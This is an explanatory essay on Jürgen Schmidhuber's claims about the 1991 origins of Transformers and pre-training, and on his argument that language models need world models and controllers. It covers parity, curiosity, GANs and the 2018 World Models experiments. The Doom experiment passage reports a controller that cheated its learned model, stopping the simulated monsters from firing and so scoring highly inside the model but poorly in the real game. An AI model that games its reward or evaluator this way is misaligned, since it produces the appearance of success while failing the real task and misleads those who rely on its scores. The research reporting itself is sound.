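# Jürgen Schmidhuber on large language models and their limits

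## Schmidhuber's position and the terms needed to follow it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are changed gradually during training to improve the outputs. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design for speech, text and other sequences that he published with his student Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has claimed that his Munich group published its main ingredients in 1991. He has also argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, will not by itself become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board.

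### From Munich to Tokyo

In Kreye's *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, a 2023 magazine interview, Schmidhuber dates his first publishable AI research to about 1985. He received his doctorate from the Technical University of Munich in 1991, according to the European Commission's short profile *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. That year Hochreiter, his first student, wrote a diploma thesis on why the neural networks of the time failed on long sequences.

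These networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. The training algorithm sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Learning fails if the signal shrinks or grows too much. After a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold. LSTM avoids this with internal units that feed back into themselves with a weight of exactly 1.0, so an error signal can travel back a thousand steps at full strength. Small learned gates control what enters and leaves those units.

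Schmidhuber (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning* that reviewers rejected LSTM in 1995, two years before the journal *Neural Computation* published it. The essay is a history of his group's work in 1990 and 1991, and he has kept revising it, most recently in 2026. His later students Felix Gers and Alex Graves improved the design. By his figures, LSTM was used by 2017 for Google's speech recognition, the voice of Amazon's Alexa and more than 30 billion Facebook translations a week. LSTM alone would sustain his reputation, even if all his claims about 1991 turned out to be wrong.

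In 1995 he became director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where he is now scientific director. In 2014 he co-founded NNAISENSE, a company to build AI that acts in the physical world, though he now thinks the company probably came too early. Around 2021 he also joined King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he co-chairs a centre for generative AI.

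On 24 September 2026, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced Schmidhuber's newest post, as Chief Scientific Advisor to the Tokyo company, alongside his existing positions. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023, and Ha had written a paper with Schmidhuber in 2018 on networks that learn to simulate their surroundings. The announcement contrasts "static" language models with physical AI, which senses and acts in the material world through a robot or other machine, and presents physical AI as the company's future. Schmidhuber had been making the same argument for years, but when he makes it after that date, he speaks partly as an interested party.

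The company still plans to build language models, however. According to Sakana AI's (2026) account of a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, said the company would train its own series from scratch and hoped to release the first small model in spring 2027. Ha said at the same event that the plan was to train language models and world models and have them work together.

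### How a language model is made

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given some tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots produce all their text by repeating these steps.

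The first and longest stage of training, pre-training, makes those probabilities better. The probability that the network gives to a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is a product of its step-by-step predictions:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

At each position, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". The penalty is 4 bits if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 1/16, and 1 bit if it gave it 1/2 (taking logarithms to base 2). The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token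 in the text.

The penalty is also the number of bits that an ideal code based on the network's predictions would need to store the text, so a network that predicts well also compresses well. Schmidhuber describes his 1991 pre-training method in these terms, and the link between prediction and compression appears in most of his writing about intelligence.

Pre-training produces a network that continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it further on examples of good dialogue. Then they use reinforcement learning, which trains the network by rewarding or penalizing its actions, in this case the pieces of text it writes. For early chatbots, human raters compared answers, a second network was trained to imitate their preferences, and its scores served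 as the reward.

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on another source of reward, problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem, each with pages of intermediate reasoning, and four reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those of the failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25. The same network still emits one token at a time, but it now learns from its own text, based on whether each attempt succeeded and not on what a human author might have written.

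The last component is tools, which lie outside the network. Developers train the model to write commands in an agreed format. Ordinary software detects each command, carries it out (by searching the web or running code, for example) and adds the result to the model's input. If this cycle runs for hours, the model can work through a long task, trying things and responding to the results.

### Three meanings of "LLM"

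People use "LLM" for the product of any of these stages. It can mean the pre-trained predictor, which has only learned to continue text, or what the industry calls a reasoning model, which is the same network after reinforcement learning has taught it to work through problems. It can also mean an agent, which is a reasoning model together with its tools, its memory files and the software that keeps the cycle going. Ha made similar distinctions at the October symposium when he divided his company's work into pre-training, post-training and "orchestration", meaning getting several models to work together.

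Much of the later dispute depends on which of these a speaker means. For example, Schmidhuber likes to say that a baby does not learn by downloading the web, whereas ChatGPT does. This is a fair description of the predictor, but it is only partly true of a reasoning model, which has also learned from its own successes and failures. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets information that was never on the web, though in most present systems that information stays in the agent's working text and does not change the weights.

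An exchange from July 2026 shows how easily people can use the same term for different things. Alex Kantrowitz, the host of the *Big Technology Podcast*, told Schmidhuber that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, regarded the company's GPT models as the way to AGI, and asked whether Brockman was right. According to the transcript, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), Schmidhuber narrowed the question to whether a large language model "by itself" leads to AGI and answered "a clear no". He added that the people at OpenAI know this perfectly well, and that the same type of network could be one component of something larger. By then, OpenAI's GPT models were reasoning models, and the company was selling agents built on them. Brockman probably meant those systems, while Schmidhuber was ruling out the predictor alone, so the two may disagree less than the "clear no" suggests.

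In July 2024, Schmidhuber told the Chinese technology site Jazzyear that scaling up present LLMs has little to do with an AGI that learns as humans learn (田, 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*). OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later. The LLMs he was describing were predictors with added chatbot training, so it would be unfair to him and to the newer systems to read his remark as a judgment on the agents of 2026.

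### His first reaction to ChatGPT

In 2023, when ChatGPT was new and several well-known researchers were warning that AI might become dangerous, Schmidhuber's public statements mostly claimed early credit for the technology and reassured people about it. He told Kreye that in 1991 he had built a network on the same principles as the Transformer, the 2017 network design that ChatGPT uses. When asked which uses of AI would do the most good, he started with medicine, recalling that a network from his group had won a cancer-detection contest in 2012, and then mentioned solar cells and membranes for turning sea water into fresh water. In May 2023, *The Guardian* interviewed him under a headline that called him the "father of AI" and described the rise of AI as inevitable but nothing to fear.

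He is ambivalent about the title. When interviewers bring it up, he tends to reply that it takes an entire civilisation to build an AI, including the video gamers whose purchases paid for faster chips and the farmers who fed the gamers.

A longer conversation, recorded on 15 June 2023 for the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, gives some idea of his priorities at the time. In the list of contents that VoiceRank reproduces, the section that begins with his 1991 Transformer variant lasts nearly 27 minutes. The section on existential risk lasts about eight minutes, and the one on autonomy and curiosity, which are central to his argument that language models are incomplete, lasts six. According to the accompanying summary, he is cautiously optimistic and considers it worthwhile to try to keep advanced systems under control and in line with human values, but he thinks there are limits to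 how far anyone can guarantee this.

### The three claims

His position since then comes down to three claims. They are separate, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The first is historical. In the February 2026 revision of his essay, Schmidhuber writes that "in 1990-91, we laid foundations of Generative AI", and he matches the letters of "GPT" (generative pre-trained Transformer) to papers that his group published in those two years. Ha goes further in the preface to *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, June 2026), saying that virtually every core building block of today's language models came out of that one laboratory within a few months. His claim is harder to defend than Schmidhuber's. Schmidhuber does not say that his group could have built ChatGPT. He points out that computing power has become ten times cheaper every five years, so it is now about ten million times cheaper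 than in 1991, and he credits large companies with turning academic inventions into services that people use.

The second claim, about design, is that "the foundation model alone is not an AI", as Schmidhuber said in the July 2026 interview with Kantrowitz. He used "foundation model" to mean a large pre-trained network that serves as a prediction machine. In his view, an intelligent agent needs at least two parts, a world model and a controller. The world model predicts what the agent will observe after each possible action, and a language model could fill that role. The controller is a network that chooses the actions and uses the world model to plan them. The agent must also collect its own data by trying things out, as a baby does when it waves a hand and watches what changes. According to Schmidhuber, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025 used elements of a design he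 published in 2015, in which a controller learns by reinforcement to query a world model.

The third claim is about the goal. Ha and Schmidhuber write, "No AGI without mastery of the real world!" and add that this was already obvious in 1991. In *Five Months in Munich*, the newsletter writer akmaier found the priority claims in that text familiar and this forward-looking part the most interesting. The claim depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Schmidhuber counts physical work as part of general intelligence, and his standard example is the plumber. Many others use "AGI" to mean human-level ability at work done on a computer, so a system could meet their definition without being able to do physical work.

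Schmidhuber has been optimistic about AI's progress for most of his life, though someone who read only the second and third claims might take him for a sceptic who expects the field to stall. As a teenager in the 1970s he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein, he told 田, until it occurred to him that he might instead build an artificial scientist far more intelligent than any human and let it solve the problems he could not. According to the biography in ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), from an April workshop on world models, his main goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He said in 2023 that many of his fellow computer science students had thought this would take much longer than a lifetime, perhaps thousands of years, and that a lot of them had recently changed their minds.

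Schmidhuber has not changed his position, though he has become more specific about the obstacles. In a September technical note, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that self-improving software has become practical, but that full self-improvement still needs hardware that can improve itself too. Robots are improving more slowly than software. He told Kantrowitz that today's walking robots are perhaps three times better than those of 25 years ago, and that no engineer can yet build anything to match a human hand. He still hopes to see full self-improvement in his lifetime.

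## His claim that the Transformer and pre-training began in 1991

Schmidhuber's historical claim depends mainly on two technical reports from his time in Munich. Ha and Schmidhuber match the T in "GPT" to a report of 26 March 1991 on fast weight programmers, and the P to one of 30 April on pre-training. Schmidhuber traces the G to his work on artificial curiosity. Conference papers from the same year describe both the fast weight and pre-training methods in enough detail to compare them with those companies use now.

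### A network that sets another network's weights

An ordinary recurrent network's weights stay fixed after training, so it has to keep its short-term memory in the activity of its units. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, put the memory in the weights instead. He used two non-recurrent networks. The "slow" network reads each input and computes changes to the weights of the "fast" network, which reads the same input and produces the output. Training adjusts only the slow network, which learns what to store.

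Schmidhuber's slow network has one output for each input and output unit of the fast network, and it changes each fast weight by the product of the outputs for the two units that weight connects. For a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 2,000 outputs. The more obvious design, with one output for every fast weight, would take a million and soon becomes impractical as networks grow. He called the two groups of outputs FROM and TO. They are now called the key and the value, and the grid of all their products is an outer product, written v ⊗ k.

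In its modern form, the system computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each input, and then does two things:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

yₜ = Wₜ qₜ

The first line stores the new pair in the fast weights W, which start at zero, and the second reads the memory with the query. Since W is just the sum of everything stored so far, and (v ⊗ k) q equals v multiplied by the dot product k · q, the output can also be written as

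yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ)

This is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The attention in the 2017 Transformer also compares a query with keys and mixes the values, but it first passes the match scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and forces them to add up to 1:

yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ exp(kⱼ · qₜ) / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ · qₜ)

Suppose the memory holds the value 5 under the key (1,0) and the value 3 under the key (0,1), and the query is (1,0). The match scores are 1 and 0. Without softmax, the answer is 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 5. With softmax, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and the answer is about 4.46. Softmax is less accurate for this query but more accurate for a larger one. If the query is (10,0), the answer without softmax grows to 50, while softmax gives almost all the weight to the matching key and returns about 4.9999.

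This ability to pick one entry out of many matters a great deal in practice. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) report that plain linear Transformers perform much worse than softmax Transformers. They also point out that a Transformer without softmax stores every key and value it has seen, yet is no more powerful than a fast weight matrix of fixed size.

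Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) made the formal comparison with the 1991 work in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. They proved that the linear Transformers other researchers had recently proposed are fast weight programmers "apart from normalisation", the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1. Their equations also show two smaller differences. The 1991 system squashed its fast weights into a limited range after each change, and it had no separately learned query because the fast network read the input directly.

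The experiments in the 1991 paper were tiny, as one would expect at the time. Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, trained a system with three fast weights to switch its output on at the first B after the latest A in a stream of letters. It learned this within 800 steps using the outer product, the rule that became famous, and within 300 using one output per weight. In a second experiment, the system remembered which of three slots a driver had parked in, but Bergner used only one output per weight, so the paper tested the outer product on only the first task.

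### Correcting a stored value

The plain sum has an obvious weakness, which is that it can only add. If the example above continues and the value under the key (1,0) changes from 5 to 2, the memory adds the new value to the old one and returns 7. (Softmax attention would keep both entries and return a blend of about 3.42, though a Transformer can use word order to favour the newer one.)

Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting method from 1960. The system first looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, and then stores only the difference:

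Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁ kₜ) ⊗ kₜ

The network learns to set a write strength β, between 0 and 1, for each input. With β = 1, the system finds 5, adds 2 − 5 = −3 and returns 2 from then on.

A fixed matrix can also fill up. Keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, and a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 such keys. When Schlag and colleagues tested linear attention with keys of that size, errors began to build up at about 60 stored pairs. Softmax attention had trouble only above 500 pairs.

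They then trained language models of about 90 million weights on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. The ordinary Transformer reached 29.6, the linear one 33.0 and the delta-rule version 31.5. When the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset, the linear Transformer's plain addition broke down, with a perplexity above 260, whereas the delta-rule version reached 29.4. A Transformer designed for long texts did better, at 25.5, but needed about 48 times as much memory.

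Other researchers did not find an efficient way to train such layers on many words in parallel until 2024. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old contents fade at a rate that depends on the input, and Irie and Gershman note that it has outperformed the plain delta rule on language. Two Chinese language models from the autumn of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, use layers of this kind. In Kimi Linear, different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Both models keep ordinary softmax attention in about a quarter of their layers, presumably because exact recall is still easier with it. So the 1991 mechanism is in serious use again, but in an improved form and alongside softmax attention.

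### Prediction as a first stage of learning

The other half of the claim concerns the history compressor. In the conference version, *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, Schmidhuber advises readers, whatever their final goal, to "train a network to predict its next input from the previous ones". Inputs that the network predicts correctly carry no new information, so it passes only the inputs it failed to predict to a second network, along with the time each occurred. The second network learns to predict those inputs and passes the ones it gets wrong to a third, and so on.

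Suppose the bottom network reads English letter by letter and has learned that "u" follows "q". It may fail to predict a "q" and pass it up to the next level, but it predicts the "u" that follows and doesn't pass it up. The higher network gets a shorter sequence, in which events that were far apart in the text are close together. No information is lost, because the lower network can regenerate the missing letters. In 1991 this was a way around the problem described in Hochreiter's thesis, that error signals faded over long stretches of input.

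Hochreiter also ran the experiments. Conventional recurrent networks made no progress on a task with gaps of 20 steps between related events, even after more than a million training sequences. A two-network version of the compressor usually needed fewer than 5,000.

The system does resemble GPT in that a network first learns to predict raw sequences without labels, and what it learns makes later tasks easier. In one section of the paper, Schmidhuber also treats the network's outputs as probabilities and measures the surprise of an event as −log p, which language models minimise in pre-training. But he used it to decide how strongly an event should affect the higher network. The compressor also helps by discarding whatever it can predict, while a GPT model keeps every token in its context and developers train the same weights further for other tasks. In a 1988 report that Schmidhuber's paper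 cites, the linguist Jeffrey Elman had already trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word. Schmidhuber's new idea was to make prediction a general first stage for other kinds of learning.

The two-network version is also the basis of his claim to distillation, the practice of training one network to imitate another. The higher network, or "chunker", learns from the surprises. The lower one, the "automatizer", has to predict the chunker's internal state as well as its own next input, which pushes it to learn what the chunker has learned. As it improves, it passes fewer surprises up, until ideally the chunker has nothing left to do. Schmidhuber warned that he had no proof that the process was stable, and that the automatizer might forget earlier predictions. Today's developers usually train a small model on the finished outputs of a large one, as DeepSeek did in 2025 when it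 trained smaller models on text written by its reasoning model R1. Both methods transfer knowledge between networks, but the 1991 networks learned together, and the automatizer copied the chunker's internal states.

### What it means to have been first

If "first" refers to the mathematics, Schmidhuber is right about linear attention but only partly right about the Transformer. The 2017 design uses softmax, and most leading language models have relied on the sharp recall it provides since Transformers replaced LSTMs in the late 2010s. akmaier accepts the mathematical link but lists other things the 2017 paper combined, including several attention operations run in parallel, information about word order, a training recipe, and matrix shapes that suited the available chips. Ha's phrase "the very first Transformer variant" is defensible only if softmax and most of that list are optional. The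 match is looser for pre-training, because the two methods share a training signal and a purpose but work by different mechanisms.

His case is strong on dates. The linear Transformers that Schlag and colleagues analysed appeared in 2020 and 2021, about thirty years after the Munich report. But if priority goes to the oldest matching equation, it belongs to work done before 1991. Irie and Gershman trace the algebra that connects fast weights with attention to a 1964 paper by Mark Aizerman and colleagues, and memories built from outer products go back to the early 1960s. Schlag and colleagues reply that these older systems stored given patterns by a fixed rule, whereas the 1991 network learned which patterns to create and connect. This is a good answer, and I expect defenders of the 2017 paper to argue in the same way that a new part can turn an old equation into a different invention.

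It is harder to show that the 1991 work influenced later researchers. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in 2014 so that a recurrent network could look back at every word of the source sentence. Neither their paper nor the 2017 Transformer paper cites the fast weight work. Both cite LSTM, and the 2014 paper also discusses a similar method by Schmidhuber's former student Alex Graves. According to Irie and Gershman, a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues already contained the derivation linking fast weights to attention, but it came two years after Bahdanau's paper. Pre-training has a similar history. When Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first GPT model in 2018, they named as their closest predecessors two recent projects that had pre-trained LSTMs on text. The missing citations don't prove that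 nobody knew the older work, but most likely others reinvented these ideas, and Schmidhuber's Munich group influenced them mainly through LSTM.

Schmidhuber told 田 that even scientists who unintentionally reinvent something must publish a correction and credit the original inventor in all later papers and talks. He also suggested that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun should lose their Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for failing to credit earlier work by his group and others. According to akmaier, Schmidhuber thinks the inventor should get credit for inventing a method and the populariser for popularising it.

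This is a reasonable rule about citation, and it applies directly to linear attention. Under the same rule, the 2017 paper would only need to mention the fast weight programmer as a closely related method. The rule also cannot establish whether the Transformer began in 1991, because the duty to cite earlier work exists whether or not that work led to anything.

### Quadratic cost and the parity problem

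Schmidhuber also uses the 1991 design to criticise the current one. Softmax attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 100,000 tokens about 5 billion. He told 田 that an input a hundred times longer needs ten thousand times the computation, but only a hundred times with his linear version. The linear models were in fact faster in tests by Schlag and colleagues, processing about 63,000 words a second against the ordinary Transformer's 33,000, though they had the benefit of specially written software. They need less computation because their matrix stays the same size however long the text is, but the fixed size also limits their memory.

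His other complaint is about parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1. He said that Transformers "fail to generalise on it".

In theory, Transformers can do better than this suggests. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a Transformer that solves parity for strings of any length. Its first layer counts the 1s, and its second checks whether the position with that number is even or odd. The network needs the string's total length in advance, which a language model reading from left to right does not have. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed that requirement with a four-layer design that uses ordinary softmax attention.

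They also proved that one layer is not enough to compute parity. They counted how many single-bit changes to a string would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity the average is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For any function that a one-layer Transformer can compute, the average grows little faster than the square root of n.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (2023), Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber trained several networks on parity and tested them on longer strings. They counted a string as correct only if the network was right at every position.

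| Network | Lengths seen in training | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.1% | 0.1% |
| Unnormalised linear Transformer | 77.9% | 0.2% |
| Delta rule | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Delta rule with recurrence | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |

Schmidhuber is right about trained Transformers, but the linear version descended from his 1991 system fails in the same way, as his own paper shows. The squashing function in the original does not prevent this. On a string of only 1s, the slow network outputs the same change at every step, so each fast weight moves in one direction towards a limit. After enough steps, the weights for an even and an odd count are almost identical.

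In these tests, feeding the network's previous output back in as input, which is ordinary recurrence, solved the problem. A small change to the delta rule can also solve it, and Irie and Gershman recommend letting the write strength go up to 2 instead of 1. If the network writes the value 0 with strength 2, a stored 5 becomes −5, and the next such write turns it back into 5, so the sign of the stored number keeps track of parity.

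An ordinary Transformer can also solve the problem by writing out its intermediate steps. For the string 1101, it can write the running answer after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1. Each new digit depends only on the last one written and the next bit, so the text serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's internal state. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach this to a one-layer Transformer if the training examples include the correct intermediate steps. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which applies to a network that has to answer in a single pass.

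Schmidhuber's remark about parity predates reasoning models, and it still applies to a Transformer that must answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the steps, and an agent can count the 1s with a line of code. Writing out the steps takes more computation than running the code, because a string of a million bits needs a million steps, and with softmax attention each step attends to all the previous ones.

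## His argument that prediction is only half of intelligence

Schmidhuber argues that predicting what comes next and deciding what to do are different tasks, and that pre-training teaches only prediction. He would therefore consider a language model incomplete even if it solved parity perfectly. He returned to this distinction throughout a June 2026 interview on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. His hosts, Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2026), summarised his view as being that language models imitate the web very well, but "that's only half the problem". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, though neither fraction is a measurement.

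### The controller and the world model

His alternative, which pairs a controller with a world model, dates from 1990. *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward and pain reach the agent as special inputs. A robot might receive positive numbers while its battery charges, for example, and negative ones when it hits a wall. The world model receives each action and the current observation, and learns to predict the next observation and reward. It needs no teacher, because each prediction can be compared with the real outcome a moment later.

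Once the model is good enough, the controller can use it to try out action sequences before acting. Suppose a robot's battery is low, reaching the charger is worth +10 and hitting a chair is worth -4. For the direct route, the model predicts a collision and then the charger, a total of 6. For the route around the chair, it predicts a total of 10, so the robot takes that one. If someone has moved the chair in the meantime, the robot may still hit it, and the model can learn from its wrong prediction. In the transcript from StationLM, Schmidhuber calls these trials "mental experiments" and says they are useful because real ones are expensive.

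The model can also help to train the controller. Because the world model is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted reward, and adjust the controller's weights accordingly. A robot can't observe in the real world how much better it would have done by steering slightly further left. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this method with Dyna, a design by Sutton that also uses a learned model to improve its behaviour but stores that model as a table. Other researchers had trained controllers through simpler networks in the 1980s, as Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) acknowledge in *World Models*. Schmidhuber's version used recurrent networks.

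He draws on this design when he contrasts a baby with a model that learns by "downloading the web". In his account, a baby at first doesn't know that it has a hand, and has to learn which signals to its muscles change what it sees. He says physicists similarly learn a little from downloading papers, but then run experiments to get data that nobody had before.

He is right that pre-training gives a network no way to run an experiment, but this matters less than the comparison suggests because the web is full of reports of other people's experiments. A network trained only on how often umbrellas and rain occur together couldn't learn which causes which, but plenty of text explains it. The problem is more serious where nobody has done the experiment or where people rarely write down what they know, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

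### Planning by subgoals

Planning one small step at a time soon becomes impossible. With four possible actions per step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 steps. If the agent first picks a good halfway point, it can search two stretches of 10 steps separately, which means checking about two million sequences. With three intermediate points, it has to check only about 4,000.

Boston Global Forum's *Learning to Think* (2025) describes Schmidhuber's 1990 system as planning at the level of milliseconds, and dates his network for generating subgoals to 1991. MLST's notes for an August 2024 interview date the subgoal work to April 1990, but he saw the problem early in either case. The arithmetic above assumes that somebody has already found good intermediate points, and a poor one can make the agent miss the best route. On his own page, Danijar Hafner, who later developed some of the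 best-known agents with world models, still lists breaking long tasks into subgoals among his main research questions.

### Artificial curiosity

An agent that makes its own data also needs a way to choose what to try. Schmidhuber rewards it for experiments from which its world model learns something. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) compares the two main versions of this rule that he has used.

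In the 1990 version, the controller's reward is the model's prediction error, e:

rₜ = eₜ

The model is trained to reduce its prediction error, and the controller is rewarded for finding situations where that error is high, so each network's gain is the other's loss. Once the model has learned to predict the results of an action, the reward for that action disappears and the controller shifts to new ones.

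Rewarding an agent for its prediction error works well in a world without randomness. But suppose the agent can either watch a television showing random noise or play with a toy. Nobody can predict the noise, so the error stays at 1.0 however long the agent watches. With the toy, the errors over five attempts are 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Five looks at the television earn a total reward of 5.0 and five attempts with the toy earn 2.5, so the agent keeps choosing the television.

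In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the improvement in the model's predictions:

rₜ = eₜ₋₁ − eₜ

The television now gives no reward, because the error never falls. The toy gives a total reward of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8, equal to the total fall in error, and then it becomes boring too. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, says that babies and scientists likewise lose interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable.

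The newer rule is harder to apply because one lucky guess can look like learning. In a 1995 version, the reward was how much an observation changed the model's probabilities. None of these rules measures whether a fact is worth knowing. An agent could get large rewards for memorising a telephone directory, so curiosity has to be combined with rewards for something useful.

### GANs and the "G" in GPT

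Schmidhuber says the 1990 rule contained the principle of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became famous after 2014 for producing realistic images. A GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

He gets from curiosity to a GAN by limiting each trial to a single action, producing an image. The controller receives no input beforehand. In a fixed share of the trials, a real picture replaces the controller's image. The environment then returns 1 if the image belongs to the set of real pictures and 0 if it doesn't, and the world model predicts that result. The controller's reward comes from the model's errors, so it learns to make images that the model predicts are real.

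The derivation works, and noise is not a problem because the answer for each image is fixed. But the general curiosity rule does not include replacing some images with real pictures or asking whether an image is real. These two additions turn a method for exploring a world into one for imitating a collection of pictures. It is therefore fair to call a GAN a special case of the 1990 scheme, and also to credit the people who found that special case and made it work.

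In his 2024 interview with 田, Schmidhuber also traced the G in GPT to this work. This is the weakest of his three matches. OpenAI's phrase "generative pre-training" refers to learning to predict text rather than label it. During pre-training, a GPT model is one network reducing one penalty, with no opponent trying to increase it. The 1991 history compressor would be a better candidate for the G, because it at least learned to predict sequences. His claim makes more sense for "generative AI" more broadly, which includes the images and deepfakes that GANs made possible.

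### The 2018 experiments

In 1991 computers were too slow to test most of this on anything complicated. Ha and Schmidhuber tested it in 2018 on two video games. Their agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers (32 in the first game). A recurrent network, the memory, predicted the next list from the current one and the chosen action. A very small controller used the current list and the memory's internal state to choose an action.

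In the first game, a car-racing simulation, the vision network had about 4.3 million weights, the memory about 420,000 and the controller only 867. The two large networks learned from 10,000 recordings of an agent acting at random, without using the score. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the controller by testing many versions of its weights and moving towards the ones that scored best.

With vision alone, the car wobbled and averaged 632 points. Adding the memory raised its average to 906 over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the game and better than the previous best of 838. But the controller did no planning. It only read the memory's internal state, which already contained information about what was likely to happen next. The experiment shows that learning to predict produces information useful for driving, which is a good argument for prediction but doesn't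 test his claim about planning.

The second experiment is closer to his theory. The controller trained entirely inside the world model, on a scenario from the shooting game *Doom* in which the agent had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. At first it learned to cheat by moving in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing, a trick that was useless in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story under the title "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

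Ha and Schmidhuber made cheating harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, higher than the controllers that had nearly perfect scores inside the model. The best controller easily passed the required 750 steps, though its results varied widely between attempts. The table also shows a danger in Schmidhuber's design. A controller that searches a model for high rewards will tend to find the model's mistakes, and only a test in the real world reveals them.

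Random recordings were enough for these games, but the paper says that harder tasks would need an agent that repeatedly explores, improves its model and trains again, perhaps out of curiosity. Hafner's Dreamer agents have since taken the approach much further. Hafner told the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that the world model in Dreamer 4 can learn from diverse real-world data, and that agents can train successfully inside it without interacting with the environment.

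Language models also serve as the world model in some agents, as Schmidhuber said they could. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an LLM reads a description of a game and a possible move, then writes a prediction of the outcome and reward. The agent compares these predictions for each possible move. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. A fixed LLM uses records of earlier experiments to predict how proposed ones will turn out. The system then runs a few of the most promising proposals and adds the actual results to the records.

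### Reasoning models also choose actions

The distinction between predicting and deciding was clear when language models only learned to continue text, but it is much less clear for reasoning models. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes writing as a series of decisions, in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and each new token is an action. In Schmidhuber's terms, this makes the language model a controller.

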